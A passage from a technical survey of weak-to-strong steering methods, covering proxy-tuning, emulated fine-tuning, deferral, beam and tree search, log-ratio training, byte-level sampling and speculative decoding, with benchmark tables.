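Here c is the share of drafts that the program rejects. The small aligned model contributes c × p_S+(v), and the surviving drafts add something between nothing and p_L(v). The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. When it holds, the rejection probability is

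μ_v = ( p_L(v) + c × p_S+(v) − s(v) ) / p_L(v),

which, unlike the other three rules, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The Yo-Yo Ma example fails the condition. The implicit reward gives Beijing 0.130 and the small aligned model gives it 0.50, so c can be at most 0.26. Raising Paris from 0.35 to 0.818 would require c to be at least 1.04. No rejection rule could raise Paris above 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.45, or 0.64, which is the result of keeping Paris whenever the large base model drafts it and rejecting everything else. Hammal and colleagues illustrate the failure with a similar case, in which the large base model and the small aligned model assign the highest probability to different tokens.

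The actual deferral rules do much worse on this example. The large base model gives the year a probability of 0.60, high enough for all three rules to accept it. At every setting Hammal and colleagues tested, the year ends up at 0.60 to 0.62. The implicit reward reduces it to 0.05, because alignment makes a year much less likely in the small pair, and the reward applies that shift regardless of the large model's confidence.

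Deferral is safer, however, when the ratios are unreliable, because its formula never gives a token a probability above p_L(v) + p_S+(v). A token with low probability under both models therefore stays improbable.

### Comparing the rules

Hammal and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH500 and SVAMP) and two sets of common-sense and science questions (ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA). They steered OLMo 2 13B with a 1B model and Qwen 3 14B with a 1.7B model. The table gives averages over the mathematics sets, the common-sense sets and all five sets ("all"). Nudging uses λ = 0.4, the confidence bet uses λ = 0.2, and KAD uses the better of its two settings for each model family.

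| Method | OLMo 2, mathematics | OLMo 2, common sense | OLMo 2, all | Qwen 3, mathematics | Qwen 3, common sense | Qwen 3, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 40.5 | 24.5 | 34.1 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 74.1 |
| Small aligned model | 49.7 | 46.1 | 48.2 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 73.3 |
| Implicit reward | 49.9 | 59.6 | 53.7 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| Nudging | 49.1 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 78.7 |
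| KAD | 57.0 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 80.5 |
| Confidence bet | 59.0 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| Directly tuned large model | 70.5 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 88.5 | 82.3 |

For OLMo 2, the confidence bet closed 62% of the gap, compared with 49% for the implicit reward and 35% for the small aligned model alone. Its lead over the implicit reward came entirely from mathematics. On the common-sense questions, the implicit reward scored slightly higher than the confidence bet and more than 13 points higher than the small aligned model.

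In mathematics, the implicit reward scored hardly better than the 1B model, and on GSM8K it scored worse (58.4% against 62.5%). As with code, the size correction may have undone some of what the small model learned during alignment. Deferral uses the small model's probabilities unchanged whenever that model takes over. Hammal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

For Qwen 3, the methods' scores are much closer. The large base model was already within about eight points of the directly tuned one. KAD and the confidence bet tied, and the implicit reward was 1.1 points behind them. Its one-point deficit on MATH500 is a difference of five problems.

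Deferral also had a tuning advantage in the comparison. Hammal and colleagues used a small subset of the data to narrow down the margins for the confidence bet, then reported results for three. Their formula for the implicit reward has no strength setting, so they tested it only at α = 1. A fairer test would tune α on the same data used to choose λ.

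## Using the reward to choose outputs or to train

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning change the large model's probabilities before it generates each token. Another method is to leave those probabilities unchanged, have the large model generate several candidates, and use the pair of small models only to choose which to keep.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to choose outputs with the reward. The large model writes N complete responses, and the program returns the one with the highest summed log-ratio. In the earlier two-token example, the target was to reach the good ending 80% of the time, and token-by-token steering reached it 64% of the time. Best-of-2 reaches it 75% of the time, and best-of-4 reaches it 94%. Selection does well here because it uses only the total log-ratio for a finished response, which is correct for a base model of any size.

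However, best-of-N wastes computation. If a response goes wrong in its second sentence, the large model still generates the rest before the program discards it.

### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou and colleagues use an algorithm they call chunk-level beam search to discard weak candidates while the model is still generating them. It has three settings: the number of partial responses to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each (K), and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

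1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. For each of the W partial responses, sample K continuations of L tokens from the large model. This gives W × K candidates.
3. Score each candidate by the sum of its log-ratios from the first token of the response onwards.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores.
5. Return to step 2 until all W responses are complete, then output the one with the highest total. A response that finishes early keeps its score and stays among the candidates.

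Step 3 relies on the earlier result that the running total of log-ratios ranks unfinished responses by how promising they are.

With W = 1, K = N and no limit on L, the algorithm becomes best-of-N. With L = 1 and every token in the vocabulary as a continuation, it becomes token-level beam search for the highest log-ratio. This second setting is risky because it ignores the large model's probabilities, so the search could choose a nonsensical token like "NetMessage" only because its log-ratio is high.

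Sampling prevents this without an explicit KL penalty. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 will seldom appear among 16 samples, so the small pair can seldom select it. Sampling also limits how far the search can move from the large model. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as probable as it is under the large model, because the response must be among the N samples to be selected. For chunk-level search over n chunks, the limit is W × K^n. With W = K = 4, that is a factor of about 4 million over ten chunks, compared with 16 for best-of-16. Shorter chunks raise this limit, which gives the small pair more control over the response and the search more opportunity to exploit errors in the pair's reward.

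Shorter chunks can also make the search worse. In the two-token example, where the log-ratios favour neither opening, searching one token at a time with W = 1 and K = 4 reaches the good ending only 67% of the time. With W = K = 2 the figure is 83%, because the search often keeps both openings long enough to score their second tokens.

Selecting among the large model's outputs also cannot produce text that the model almost never writes. In the arithmetic experiment, altering the probabilities easily transferred the four hash signs, but a search over a few samples would probably never find them.

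### Sentiment, summaries and general instructions

In their first experiments, Zhou and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to write positive film reviews and to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model replaced human judges, both in providing the training preferences and in scoring the results. The tuned GPT-2 and its untuned version then guided four larger models that had only been pretrained (two larger GPT-2 models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). The search used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5 throughout. They compared it with best-of-16 and, for the GPT-2 models, with emulated fine-tuning at the best of five strengths.

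The search beat emulated fine-tuning by a wide margin on summaries and nearly matched direct tuning. On film reviews, emulated fine-tuning at a strength of 4 did better than the search. The team suggests that adjusting single tokens, such as replacing "hate" with "love", can be enough to make a review positive, while a good summary depends on longer stretches of text. With 16 candidates in each round, the search worked best with W = 1 and K = 16 on reviews, and with W = 8 and K = 2 on summaries.

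Clumsy prose could still score highly on the review task. One GPT-2 Large continuation that praised a show for "its own unique style and style of storytelling" scored 5.19, equivalent to a 99% chance of being positive.

The harder test used the open-ended instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0. The large models were already instruction-tuned, and each small pair consisted of a published 7B model, Zephyr or Tulu 2, and the version from just before its DPO training. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to its own, corrected for length. Best-of-N and the search drew the same number of candidates, 16 for the 7B and 8B models and four for the others.

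| Large model | Unsteered | EFT, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | EFT, Tulu | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 | – | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 | – | 36.0 | 39.1 |
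| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 | 20.1 | – | 18.6 | 19.8 |

The dashes mark models that could not use emulated fine-tuning because of their vocabulary or interface. The search needs only text from the large model, so it worked even on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offers only through an interface.

The search beat best-of-N in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.5 points, but much of the benefit comes from choosing among several responses. With the Zephyr pair, best-of-4 accounts for 3.6 of GPT-3.5's 4.1-point gain. The search used 100-token chunks there because resending the text to OpenAI for every short chunk would have been expensive. With such long chunks, it had few chances to discard weak partial responses early.

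Emulated fine-tuning does poorly in the table, but it was not originally meant for this setting, where the large models already had their own alignment and the pairs contained only the effect of DPO. The ranking also depends on the judge. Two reward models scored Llama 2 70B's responses under Tulu guidance, and both gave emulated fine-tuning a higher average than the search.

### Why a weaker judge can help

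On the same benchmark, Zephyr wins 13.2% of its comparisons and Tulu 9.5%, yet both improved a model that wins 34.4%. This is possible because the small pair only has to choose between the large model's responses. Suppose 35% of a large model's responses are good and the program draws two. Exactly one of them is good 45.5% of the time. If the small pair picks the good one in 60% of those cases, the final response is good 39.6% of the time. Judging by the tests on chat responses, a log-ratio can probably reach 60% accuracy.

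A small model's win rate also reflects all its weaknesses, including gaps in knowledge that it shares with its base model and that largely cancel in the log-ratio. DPO raised Tulu's win rate only from 9.0% to 9.5%, and Zephyr's from 7.5% to 13.2%, but Tulu was still the better guide for Llama 3 70B. The gain in a small model's own win rate is evidently a poor measure of how useful its log-ratio will be.

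The argument fails when the small pair's accuracy is no better than chance, as it might be for a proof that neither small model can evaluate correctly. Zhou and colleagues did not settle whether the search helps on tasks with correct answers. Using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge is also risky because a pair trained on preferences similar to the judge's could raise the win rate without making the responses more useful to people.

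### Tree search

Beam search never goes back to a candidate it has discarded, even if all its survivors turn out badly. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a partial response, and the program repeats four steps:

1. Starting at the prompt, follow the branch with the highest priority until reaching a node that has no continuations yet.
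2. Pick K of the large model's most probable next tokens at random, and let the large model extend each into a chunk of L tokens.
3. Score each new partial response by its summed log-ratio.
4. Pass the scores back up the tree, giving each earlier node the highest score among its continuations.

The priority of a node s is

R(s) + c × P(s) × √N(parent) / (1 + N(s)) × (1 + d × H(s)),

where R is the node's score, N counts visits, P is the geometric mean of the large model's token probabilities in the chunk, and H is the entropy of its next-token distribution. The settings c and d control how much the program explores. Suppose c = 1, d = 0, both branches have P = 0.4, and their parent has had ten visits. A branch that scores 2.0 after nine visits has a priority of 2.13. One that scores 1.6 after a single visit has a priority of 2.23, so the program tries the second branch next.

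After a fixed number of rounds, the program collects the finished responses from the most promising branches and returns the one that the small pair prefers. (The printed formula for this last choice divides one log-probability by the other, which would favour responses that alignment made less likely. The surrounding text describes the usual log-ratio, so this is probably a misprint.)

The method of Ding and colleagues passes the highest score up the search tree. When they passed up the average instead, as is normal in games, Llama 3 8B's score on summaries fell from 2.18 to 1.46. A game player has to allow for an opponent's replies, but a program that writes text can take the best path it finds. Removing the entropy term lowered the summary score only from 2.18 to 2.12.

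With GPT-2 pairs as guides, tree search scored higher than best-of-N and chunk-level beam search on film reviews and summaries for nearly every large model. Qwen2.5 7B's reviews scored 4.79 with tree search and 4.36 with beam search. If these scores are log-odds, as in the earlier review experiment, they correspond to a 99.2% and a 98.7% probability of positive sentiment.

The instruction-following test is more informative because its small base model had only been pretrained, a case the weak-to-strong search experiments did not cover. The small pair was Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives average scores from UltraRM, a reward model for general instructions, where higher is better. The small instruction-tuned model scored −6.13 by itself.

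| Large model | Unsteered | Best-of-N | Beam search | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −9.56 | −10.52 | −8.72 | −8.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | −9.15 | −10.40 | −9.53 | −7.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −3.05 | −1.13 | −2.21 | −1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −3.89 | −3.52 | −3.44 | −3.29 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −3.45 | −2.19 | −1.44 | −1.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.01 |

Tree search improved every model, although beam search did better on two instruction-tuned ones. The two pretrained Llama models remained worse than the 1B model guiding them. Selection cannot yield a good answer if the pretrained model generated none. Best-of-N made these two models' responses worse, so the log-ratio must have been an inaccurate score for much of their text. Selection seems better suited to refining a model that already follows instructions than to turning a pretrained model into an assistant.

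Tree search is flexible, but it requires the large model to generate extra text, because the model has to generate every chunk in the tree, including those on abandoned branches. With K = 4 and L = 5, 100 rounds would take 2,000 tokens to produce a response that might be 100 tokens long. Best-of-N can generate its candidates in parallel, but tree search has to wait for the scores from one round before choosing where to continue. If the rounds run out before any response is complete, the program returns the most promising partial response.

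### Training on the log-ratio

A search has to run again for every response. Alternatively, one can train the large model once on the small pair's reward. It then generates responses without the small models, using its usual amount of compute.

Zhou and colleagues briefly tried using the GPT-2 pair's log-ratio as the reward for reinforcement learning on film reviews. Two larger models learned faster when rewarded every five tokens than when rewarded only at the end, and they ended up writing more positive reviews than the small aligned model did.

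Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, avoid reinforcement learning. They take existing responses and adjust the large model until its own log-ratio on each one matches the small pair's. If p_θ is the large model in training, the loss for a response is

( γ log( p_θ(y | x) / p_L(y | x) ) − log( p_S+(y | x) / p_S(y | x) ) )² / length of y.

The loss is zero when the large model's log-ratio is 1/γ times the small pair's, so 1/γ acts as the strength α. The formula leaves out Z(x), so its ideal solution matches the target of emulated fine-tuning only when Z(x) is 1. The method can use any text that the small pair can score. It doesn't need labels showing which of two responses people preferred, and it worked even on responses they had rejected.

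The main experiment used Qwen2 models and the UltraFeedback preferences. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. The "chat-tuned" models are pretrained models that the team fine-tuned on ordinary conversations.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After training on the 1.5B log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, chat-tuned | 0.9 | 2.6 | – |
| 7B, chat-tuned | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
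| 1.5B Instruct | 2.4 | 4.0 | – |
| 7B Instruct | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

DPO raised the small instruction-tuned model's win rate by 1.6 points. Applying the log-ratio between the small model's versions after and before DPO raised the large 7B model's win rate by 9.9 points. The log-ratio from a 0.5B pair raised the 7B model's win rate to 45.0, even though DPO had not improved the 0.5B model. Scores for general knowledge and arithmetic stayed almost the same.

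Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain this amplification. They suspect that small models lack the capacity to act on what they have learned, which would fit the Tulu result. The strength may also explain part of the amplification. In a separate test on dialogues, a γ below 1 gave better results, and the chosen value of 0.1 amounts to a strength of 10. A large model trained this way may have moved further from its starting point than the one trained with DPO. Comparing the two at equal KL divergence would help show whether this contributes to the amplification.

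The method helped much less when the small pair was Qwen2 1.5B and its official instruction-tuned version, and the large model had only been pretrained. The large model's win rate rose from 7.7 to 9.3. Mitchell and colleagues designed up-scaling for this combination. The team's explanation is that supervised fine-tuning supplies knowledge that the log-ratio doesn't carry. Similarly, in the tree search results, pretrained Llama models gained too little from a pair of the same kind. Preferences between competent responses appear to transfer more readily than the whole change from a pretrained model to an assistant.

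### Training on text that the small pair writes

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) avoids asking the small pair to judge a larger model's text. The small pair writes the training text itself, choosing tokens by

log p_S+(v) − w log p_S(v),

where w runs from 0, which gives the small aligned model's ordinary output, to 1, which gives the pure log-ratio. A filter like the one in contrastive decoding removes tokens that p_S+ considers very unlikely. Responses written with w at 0.5 or above beat those with lower values, and their length hardly changed.

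The large model first learns to imitate these responses through supervised fine-tuning. DPO then trains it to prefer them to its own responses. With pairs of 3B models guiding Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, the method gained about 16.5% on average over the starting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

The second stage assumes that the small pair's response is always the better one, which is doubtful. The supporting proof shows only that this response has a higher implicit reward on average. When a prompt requires knowledge that the small models lack, the large model's own response may be better, and DPO would then train the large model to prefer the worse response. The large models here were less than three times the size of the small models guiding them, so the experiment provides little evidence about wider gaps.

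### Training on the large model's own text

On-policy distillation is a common way to teach one model from another. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, point out a flaw in using it with a small teacher. Even if reinforcement learning had left the teacher exactly as it was, distillation would still pull the large model towards the small one's original habits. They therefore train on the teacher's log-ratio. As the large model writes, each token v earns

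log( p_S+(v) / p_S(v) ) − λ log( p_θ(v) / p_L(v) ).

The second term penalizes changes the large model has already made, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. At any fixed point in a response, the best next-token distribution for this objective is the one that emulated fine-tuning computes with a strength of 1/λ. Training therefore adjusts the large model's weights to produce this distribution directly.

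In the experiments, small Qwen3 models were trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or instructions, and each model's log-ratio was then used to train the 8B Qwen3 model. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B, small aligned model | 25.5 | 29.0 | 46.3 |
| 8B, distilled from the 1.7B model | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
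| 8B, trained on the 1.7B log-ratio | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 4B, small aligned model | 46.5 | 29.9 | 56.1 |
| 8B, distilled from the 4B model | 43.6 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| 8B, trained on the 4B log-ratio | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.3 |

Direct reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's mathematics score to 44.5%. The 1.7B log-ratio closed 71% of the gap to that score, compared with 30% for the 1.7B model alone. With the 4B pair, the 8B model scored only one point higher than its guide on mathematics. On instructions, it barely outscored its guide with either pair. Results on code were much better than in the proxy-tuning experiments with CodeLlama, perhaps because reinforcement learning mostly improved how the Qwen models used abilities they already had.

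Fu and colleagues also tested whether the reward carries over. They took 2,048 responses from the untrained 8B model and calculated two log-ratios for every token, one from the 1.7B pair and one from the 8B model before and after its own reinforcement learning. Within a response, the median correlation between the two was 0.64. It was 0.47 when they instead compared the small aligned model with the large base model, as ordinary distillation in effect does. The small pair's reward therefore roughly approximates the one the large model would have learned itself. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.32, which suggests that they agree mainly on the few tokens with large log-ratios. Most tokens have log-ratios near zero, and their order may be mostly noise.

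The best λ was about 1.1 for the 4B pair and 1.6 for the 1.7B pair, equivalent to strengths of 0.9 and 0.6. Less weight apparently works better when the reward is less reliable. These strengths are far below the 10 that worked for Zhu and colleagues, and the difference may come from how the small models were trained. DPO keeps a model close to its base, while the reinforcement learning here had no KL penalty, so the log-ratios were probably larger before any scaling. Without the penalty, the theory also doesn't tie the log-ratios to a particular reward and β, so they reflect whatever the training changed.

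A reward extracted from older models can also train a newer one. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 7B, scored 45.2% on the mathematics problems. Training Qwen3 8B with the log-ratio between those two models as the reward raised its score to 52.5%, well above both Skywork's score and what Qwen3 8B reached through its own reinforcement learning. Skywork and Qwen3 8B are almost the same size, and Skywork's developers had used several datasets and training methods, so the result is better evidence for reusing another team's work than for guiding a large model with a small one.

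Combining rewards was less reliable. When Fu and colleagues trained one 8B model on all three 1.7B log-ratios, the mathematics and code scores were a point or two higher than with separate training, but the instruction-following score fell from 45.1% to 38.8%.

Training on the 4B log-ratio took about 25 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 165 for direct reinforcement learning on the 8B model. But reinforcement learning on the 4B model had already taken 193 hours, so anyone who has to train the small model first saves time only if they use its log-ratio to train at least two large models.

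## Vocabulary, access and computing cost

The decoding step combines three models' scores for each token, so the models must share a vocabulary. A small pair from the large model's family usually shares its vocabulary. A model can also keep its vocabulary through extensive further training, as CodeLlama did by keeping Llama 2's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that tokenisers are often public even for closed models such as GPT-4, which makes it feasible to steer those models with small open ones.

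### When the vocabularies differ

The large model's tokeniser might split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", while the small pair's splits it into "uni" and "corn". When the large model is about to write the word, it puts most of its probability on "unic". The small models have no such token, so the program has no log-ratio to add for it.

Matching tokens by spelling would make things worse. If both vocabularies contain "uni", the small pair's log-ratio for it partly reflects how much alignment changes the probability of "unicorn". The large model uses "uni" only in other words, so the program would adjust the probabilities of the wrong words.

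Forcing one model's way of splitting text into tokens on another doesn't work either. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives an example with OLMo 2 1B, whose vocabulary has a single token for "world" and the space before it. After "Hello", the model assigns this token a probability of about 0.03. If the text already ends in "Hello wor", the model assigns "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because its training text never contained the word split that way. Greedy decoding then produces "Hello worl,".

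The paper's solution, ByteSampler, turns each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte. Computers store text as bytes, each with 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. ByteSampler lists the token sequences that could have produced the text so far, letting the last token run past the end. For each possible next byte, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that continue with that byte and divides by the total for all the listed sequences.

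Here is an invented example in which the text ends with the letters "uni" and only three words fit.

| Next letter | Large model's tokens | Probability | Small model's tokens | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | unic | 0.06 | uni, corn | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| f | uniform | 0.03 | uniform | 0.05 |
| v | universe | 0.01 | uni, verse | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 |

Each model's probabilities sum to 0.10, so dividing by that total gives "c" a probability of 0.6 in the large model and 0.4 in the small model. Both numbers now refer to the same event, so the program can add and subtract their logarithms. The proxy-tuning formula works as before, with bytes in place of tokens. The program also needs a separate list that matches special tokens with the same meaning across the models, such as the one that ends a response.

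The number of token sequences that can spell a text grows exponentially with the text's length. ByteSampler keeps only those that the tokeniser would produce, which excludes, for example, "wor" followed by "ld". Only the last few tokens are then uncertain, and covering the remaining possibilities takes an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation. The method ignores the probability that a model assigns to the excluded sequences, which was small in the OLMo 2 models.

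Steering by bytes uses a slightly different calculation from steering by tokens, even when the models share a vocabulary. The decoder normalises after every byte, so it chooses the "c" of "corn" before scoring the rest of the word. The approximation that affects whole responses therefore also affects single words.

The table shows the results of steering Llama 3.1 8B with OLMo 2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. AlpacaEval 2 scores are win rates corrected for length, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

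| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 1B Instruct | Steered Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The paper describes the steered model as consistently better than both the large base model and the small aligned model that guides it, but on AlpacaEval 2 it only ties with the small model. The gains on the other two benchmarks are large. On MMLU, the large base model scores little better than guessing, probably because it handles the question format badly. The small aligned model handles the format but has less knowledge, and the steered model beats it by 24 points. Up-scaling is supposed to combine the small model's alignment with the large model's knowledge, and here it works across two model families. The experiment doesn't include a directly tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so the share of the gap between the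 base and tuned models that steering closes is unknown.

Working in bytes is slow because each model has to run once per byte, and a token usually covers several bytes. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.85 seconds to write 512 bytes normally and 13.7 seconds with ByteSampler, nearly five times as long. The two small models would add to that time. ByteSampler supports the tokenisers of Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3 and many other open models, but not those of Llama 2 or Gemma.

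Methods that choose among finished responses don't need the small and large models to share a vocabulary, because the small models can re-split the large model's text with their own shared tokeniser. This is why Zephyr and Tulu could guide Llama 3 in the weak-to-strong search experiments. A search that scores unfinished chunks may still cut a word in half, leaving an odd token at the end. This affects only the last term or two of the reward sum, and some of the distortion should cancel between the two small models.

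### Access to the large model's probabilities

Token-by-token steering ideally uses the large model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. The API also started a new reply with every request, so they could not get probabilities partway through a response.

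Because of these limits, the team could test only questions with a one-token answer. They used RealtimeQA, a collection of 3,531 multiple-choice questions from news sites, dated June 2022 to December 2023, after GPT-3.5's reported training cutoff of September 2021. The program adjusted only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, so the difference between OpenAI's vocabulary and Llama 2's didn't matter. The team left out the 1.8% of questions for which none of these four tokens was among the top five.

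For the small aligned model, the team trained Llama 2 7B further on news articles, ten for each question. This raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the log-ratio to GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers. The gain is statistically significant and came from two models that were both much weaker than GPT-3.5. But the team had searched for articles about the test questions, to avoid training on all the news since 2021. A small model trained on general news would probably have helped less.

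A short list of probabilities is more limiting when the response is longer. The program can only choose among tokens on the list, so it cannot promote one that the large model ranks sixth. Steering towards the four hash signs in the arithmetic experiment would probably have failed for this reason. The earlier DExperts test on GPT-3 was less restricted, with 100 tokens to choose from at each step.

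What a user can do with a closed model therefore depends on what its owner exposes.

| Exposed by the owner | Possible method |
|---|---|
| All next-token probabilities, after any text | full token-by-token steering |
| The top few probabilities, after any text | steering among those few tokens |
| The top few probabilities, at the start of a reply | steering of one-token answers |
| Text only, continuing from any point | chunk-level search |
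| Text only, in complete replies | best-of-N |

Liu and colleagues urge organisations to share at least their models' output probabilities, so that users can customise a model while its weights stay private. But the same probabilities would let a user subtract a safety-tuned model's log-ratio and undo part of the safety training, which gives owners a reason to hesitate.

### Running three models for every token

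If computing time were proportional to parameter count, adding two 7B models would increase the time for a 70B model by 20% and slightly more than double it for a 13B model. The measured slowdowns are larger. Liu and colleagues compared steered Llama 2 models with the chat models of the same size, using one A100 GPU for the 13B models and five for the 70B models. The table gives seconds per response.

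| Prompt and response length, in tokens | 13B chat | Steered 13B | Slowdown | 70B chat | Steered 70B | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.35 | 41.55 | 2.54 | 55.73 | 88.17 | 1.58 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 2.32 | 1.26 | 1.79 | 1.42 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 2.45 | 0.86 | 1.40 | 1.63 |

The averages are about 2.4 at 13B and 1.5 at 70B. In the first row, the 13B chat model took 0.032 seconds per token, and the two 7B models together added 0.049. Each 7B model therefore took, on average, more than three quarters as long as the 13B model, with about half the parameters. Small models evidently save less time than their size suggests, at least when a program handles one request at a time.

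The program ran the models one after another, which caused most of the delay. Within a step, the models don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time on separate GPUs and have their logits combined at the end. This shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. In a pilot test, running them in parallel took about as long as running a directly tuned model, but it used three GPUs instead of one.

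All three models also have to fit in memory. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so Llama 2 70B needs 140 GB and the 7B pair another 28 GB. If the large model is the 13B version, which needs 26 GB, the pair takes up more memory than the model it steers. Each model has to store its own intermediate results for the text so far. A small aligned model made with LoRA would need less space, because it could share most of its weights with the small base model.

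### Letting the small aligned model draft

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can check a block of several tokens, such as eight, in a single pass by computing what it would have predicted at each position. Speculative decoding uses this to save time by having a small model draft a block and the large model check it.

Mitchell and colleagues adapted the idea to emulated fine-tuning, with the small aligned model as the drafter.

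1. The small aligned model writes a block of k tokens in the usual way.
2. The large base model and the small base model each process the whole block in one pass.
3. The program now has all three models' probabilities at every position. It computes the combined distribution and samples a token from it, using the same random seed at each position as the draft did.
4. If every sampled token matches the draft, the program keeps the block and returns to step 1.
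5. If there is a mismatch, the program rewinds to the last token that matched and drafts again from there. If even the first token differs, it writes the one sampled from the combined distribution.

Sharing the random seed matters where many tokens are plausible, because two independent samples from the same distribution would often differ and the program would reject good drafts. The final text is identical to what ordinary decoding would have produced.

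The table gives tokens per second for Llama 2 70B steered by the 7B pair.

| Block size | Anthropic-HH | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| no drafting | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 14.2 |

Blocks of eight tokens worked best, with speed-ups of 2.3 and nearly 2.5 times. Longer blocks waste more drafting after the first mismatch. If each token had an independent 80% chance of matching, a block of eight would yield 3.3 usable tokens on average, and doubling the block to 16 would raise that to only 3.9.

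Drafting works because the small aligned model and the combination agree on most tokens, as the response about cauliflower suggested. The speed-up is therefore greatest where the large base model contributes least. On a task that often needs the large model's knowledge, the program would keep rewinding.

The 70B chat model alone wrote 9.3 tokens per second on ELI5, while the steered model with drafting wrote 15.1. But a directly tuned model can use speculative decoding too. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that speculative decoding raises the throughput of Llama 3 70B by 66% at the same cost per token, if the large model accepts 80% of the draft. The same gain would bring the chat model to about 15.4 tokens per second. The estimate assumes a different setup, so the close match with the steered model is partly luck. Still, it suggests that drafting can remove much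 of steering's speed disadvantage, though steering still requires keeping a third model in memory.

### Reward-shifted speculative sampling

Ordinary speculative sampling compares probabilities instead of sampled tokens. If p_draft is the drafting model's distribution and p_target is the one to reproduce, the program keeps a drafted token v with probability

min( 1, p_target(v) / p_draft(v) ).

After a rejection, speculative decoding draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model assigns less probability than the target model does, in proportion to p_target − p_draft. The resulting tokens follow the distribution p_target exactly.

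When a small aligned model drafts tokens for an unaligned large model, standard speculative sampling loses the alignment, because its acceptance test restores the large model's distribution. Most of the drafted tokens are also rejected. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), OPT-6.7B accepted 33% of the tokens drafted by OPT-125M before the smaller model was aligned and 8% afterwards.

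Li and colleagues change the rule so that it keeps the alignment. Their program accepts a draft from the small aligned model with probability

min( 1, p_L(v) / p_S(v) ),

and draws replacements in proportion to p_S+(v) × ( p_L(v)/p_S(v) − 1 ), wherever that is positive. The change amounts to setting p_target to p_S+ × p_L/p_S, the product that emulated fine-tuning uses. Dividing this by the drafter's own probability, p_S+, leaves p_L/p_S, the size correction from the regrouped formula.

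For the question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, the small aligned model drafts "Paris" 45% of the time, "Beijing" 50% and "1955" 5%. The ratios p_L/p_S are 1.75, 0.25 and 1. The program always keeps "Paris" and "1955", but keeps "Beijing" one time in four. "Paris" is the only token with a ratio above 1, so it replaces every rejected "Beijing". The final probabilities are 0.825 for "Paris", 0.125 for "Beijing" and 0.050 for "1955", while emulated fine-tuning gives 0.818, 0.130 and 0.052.

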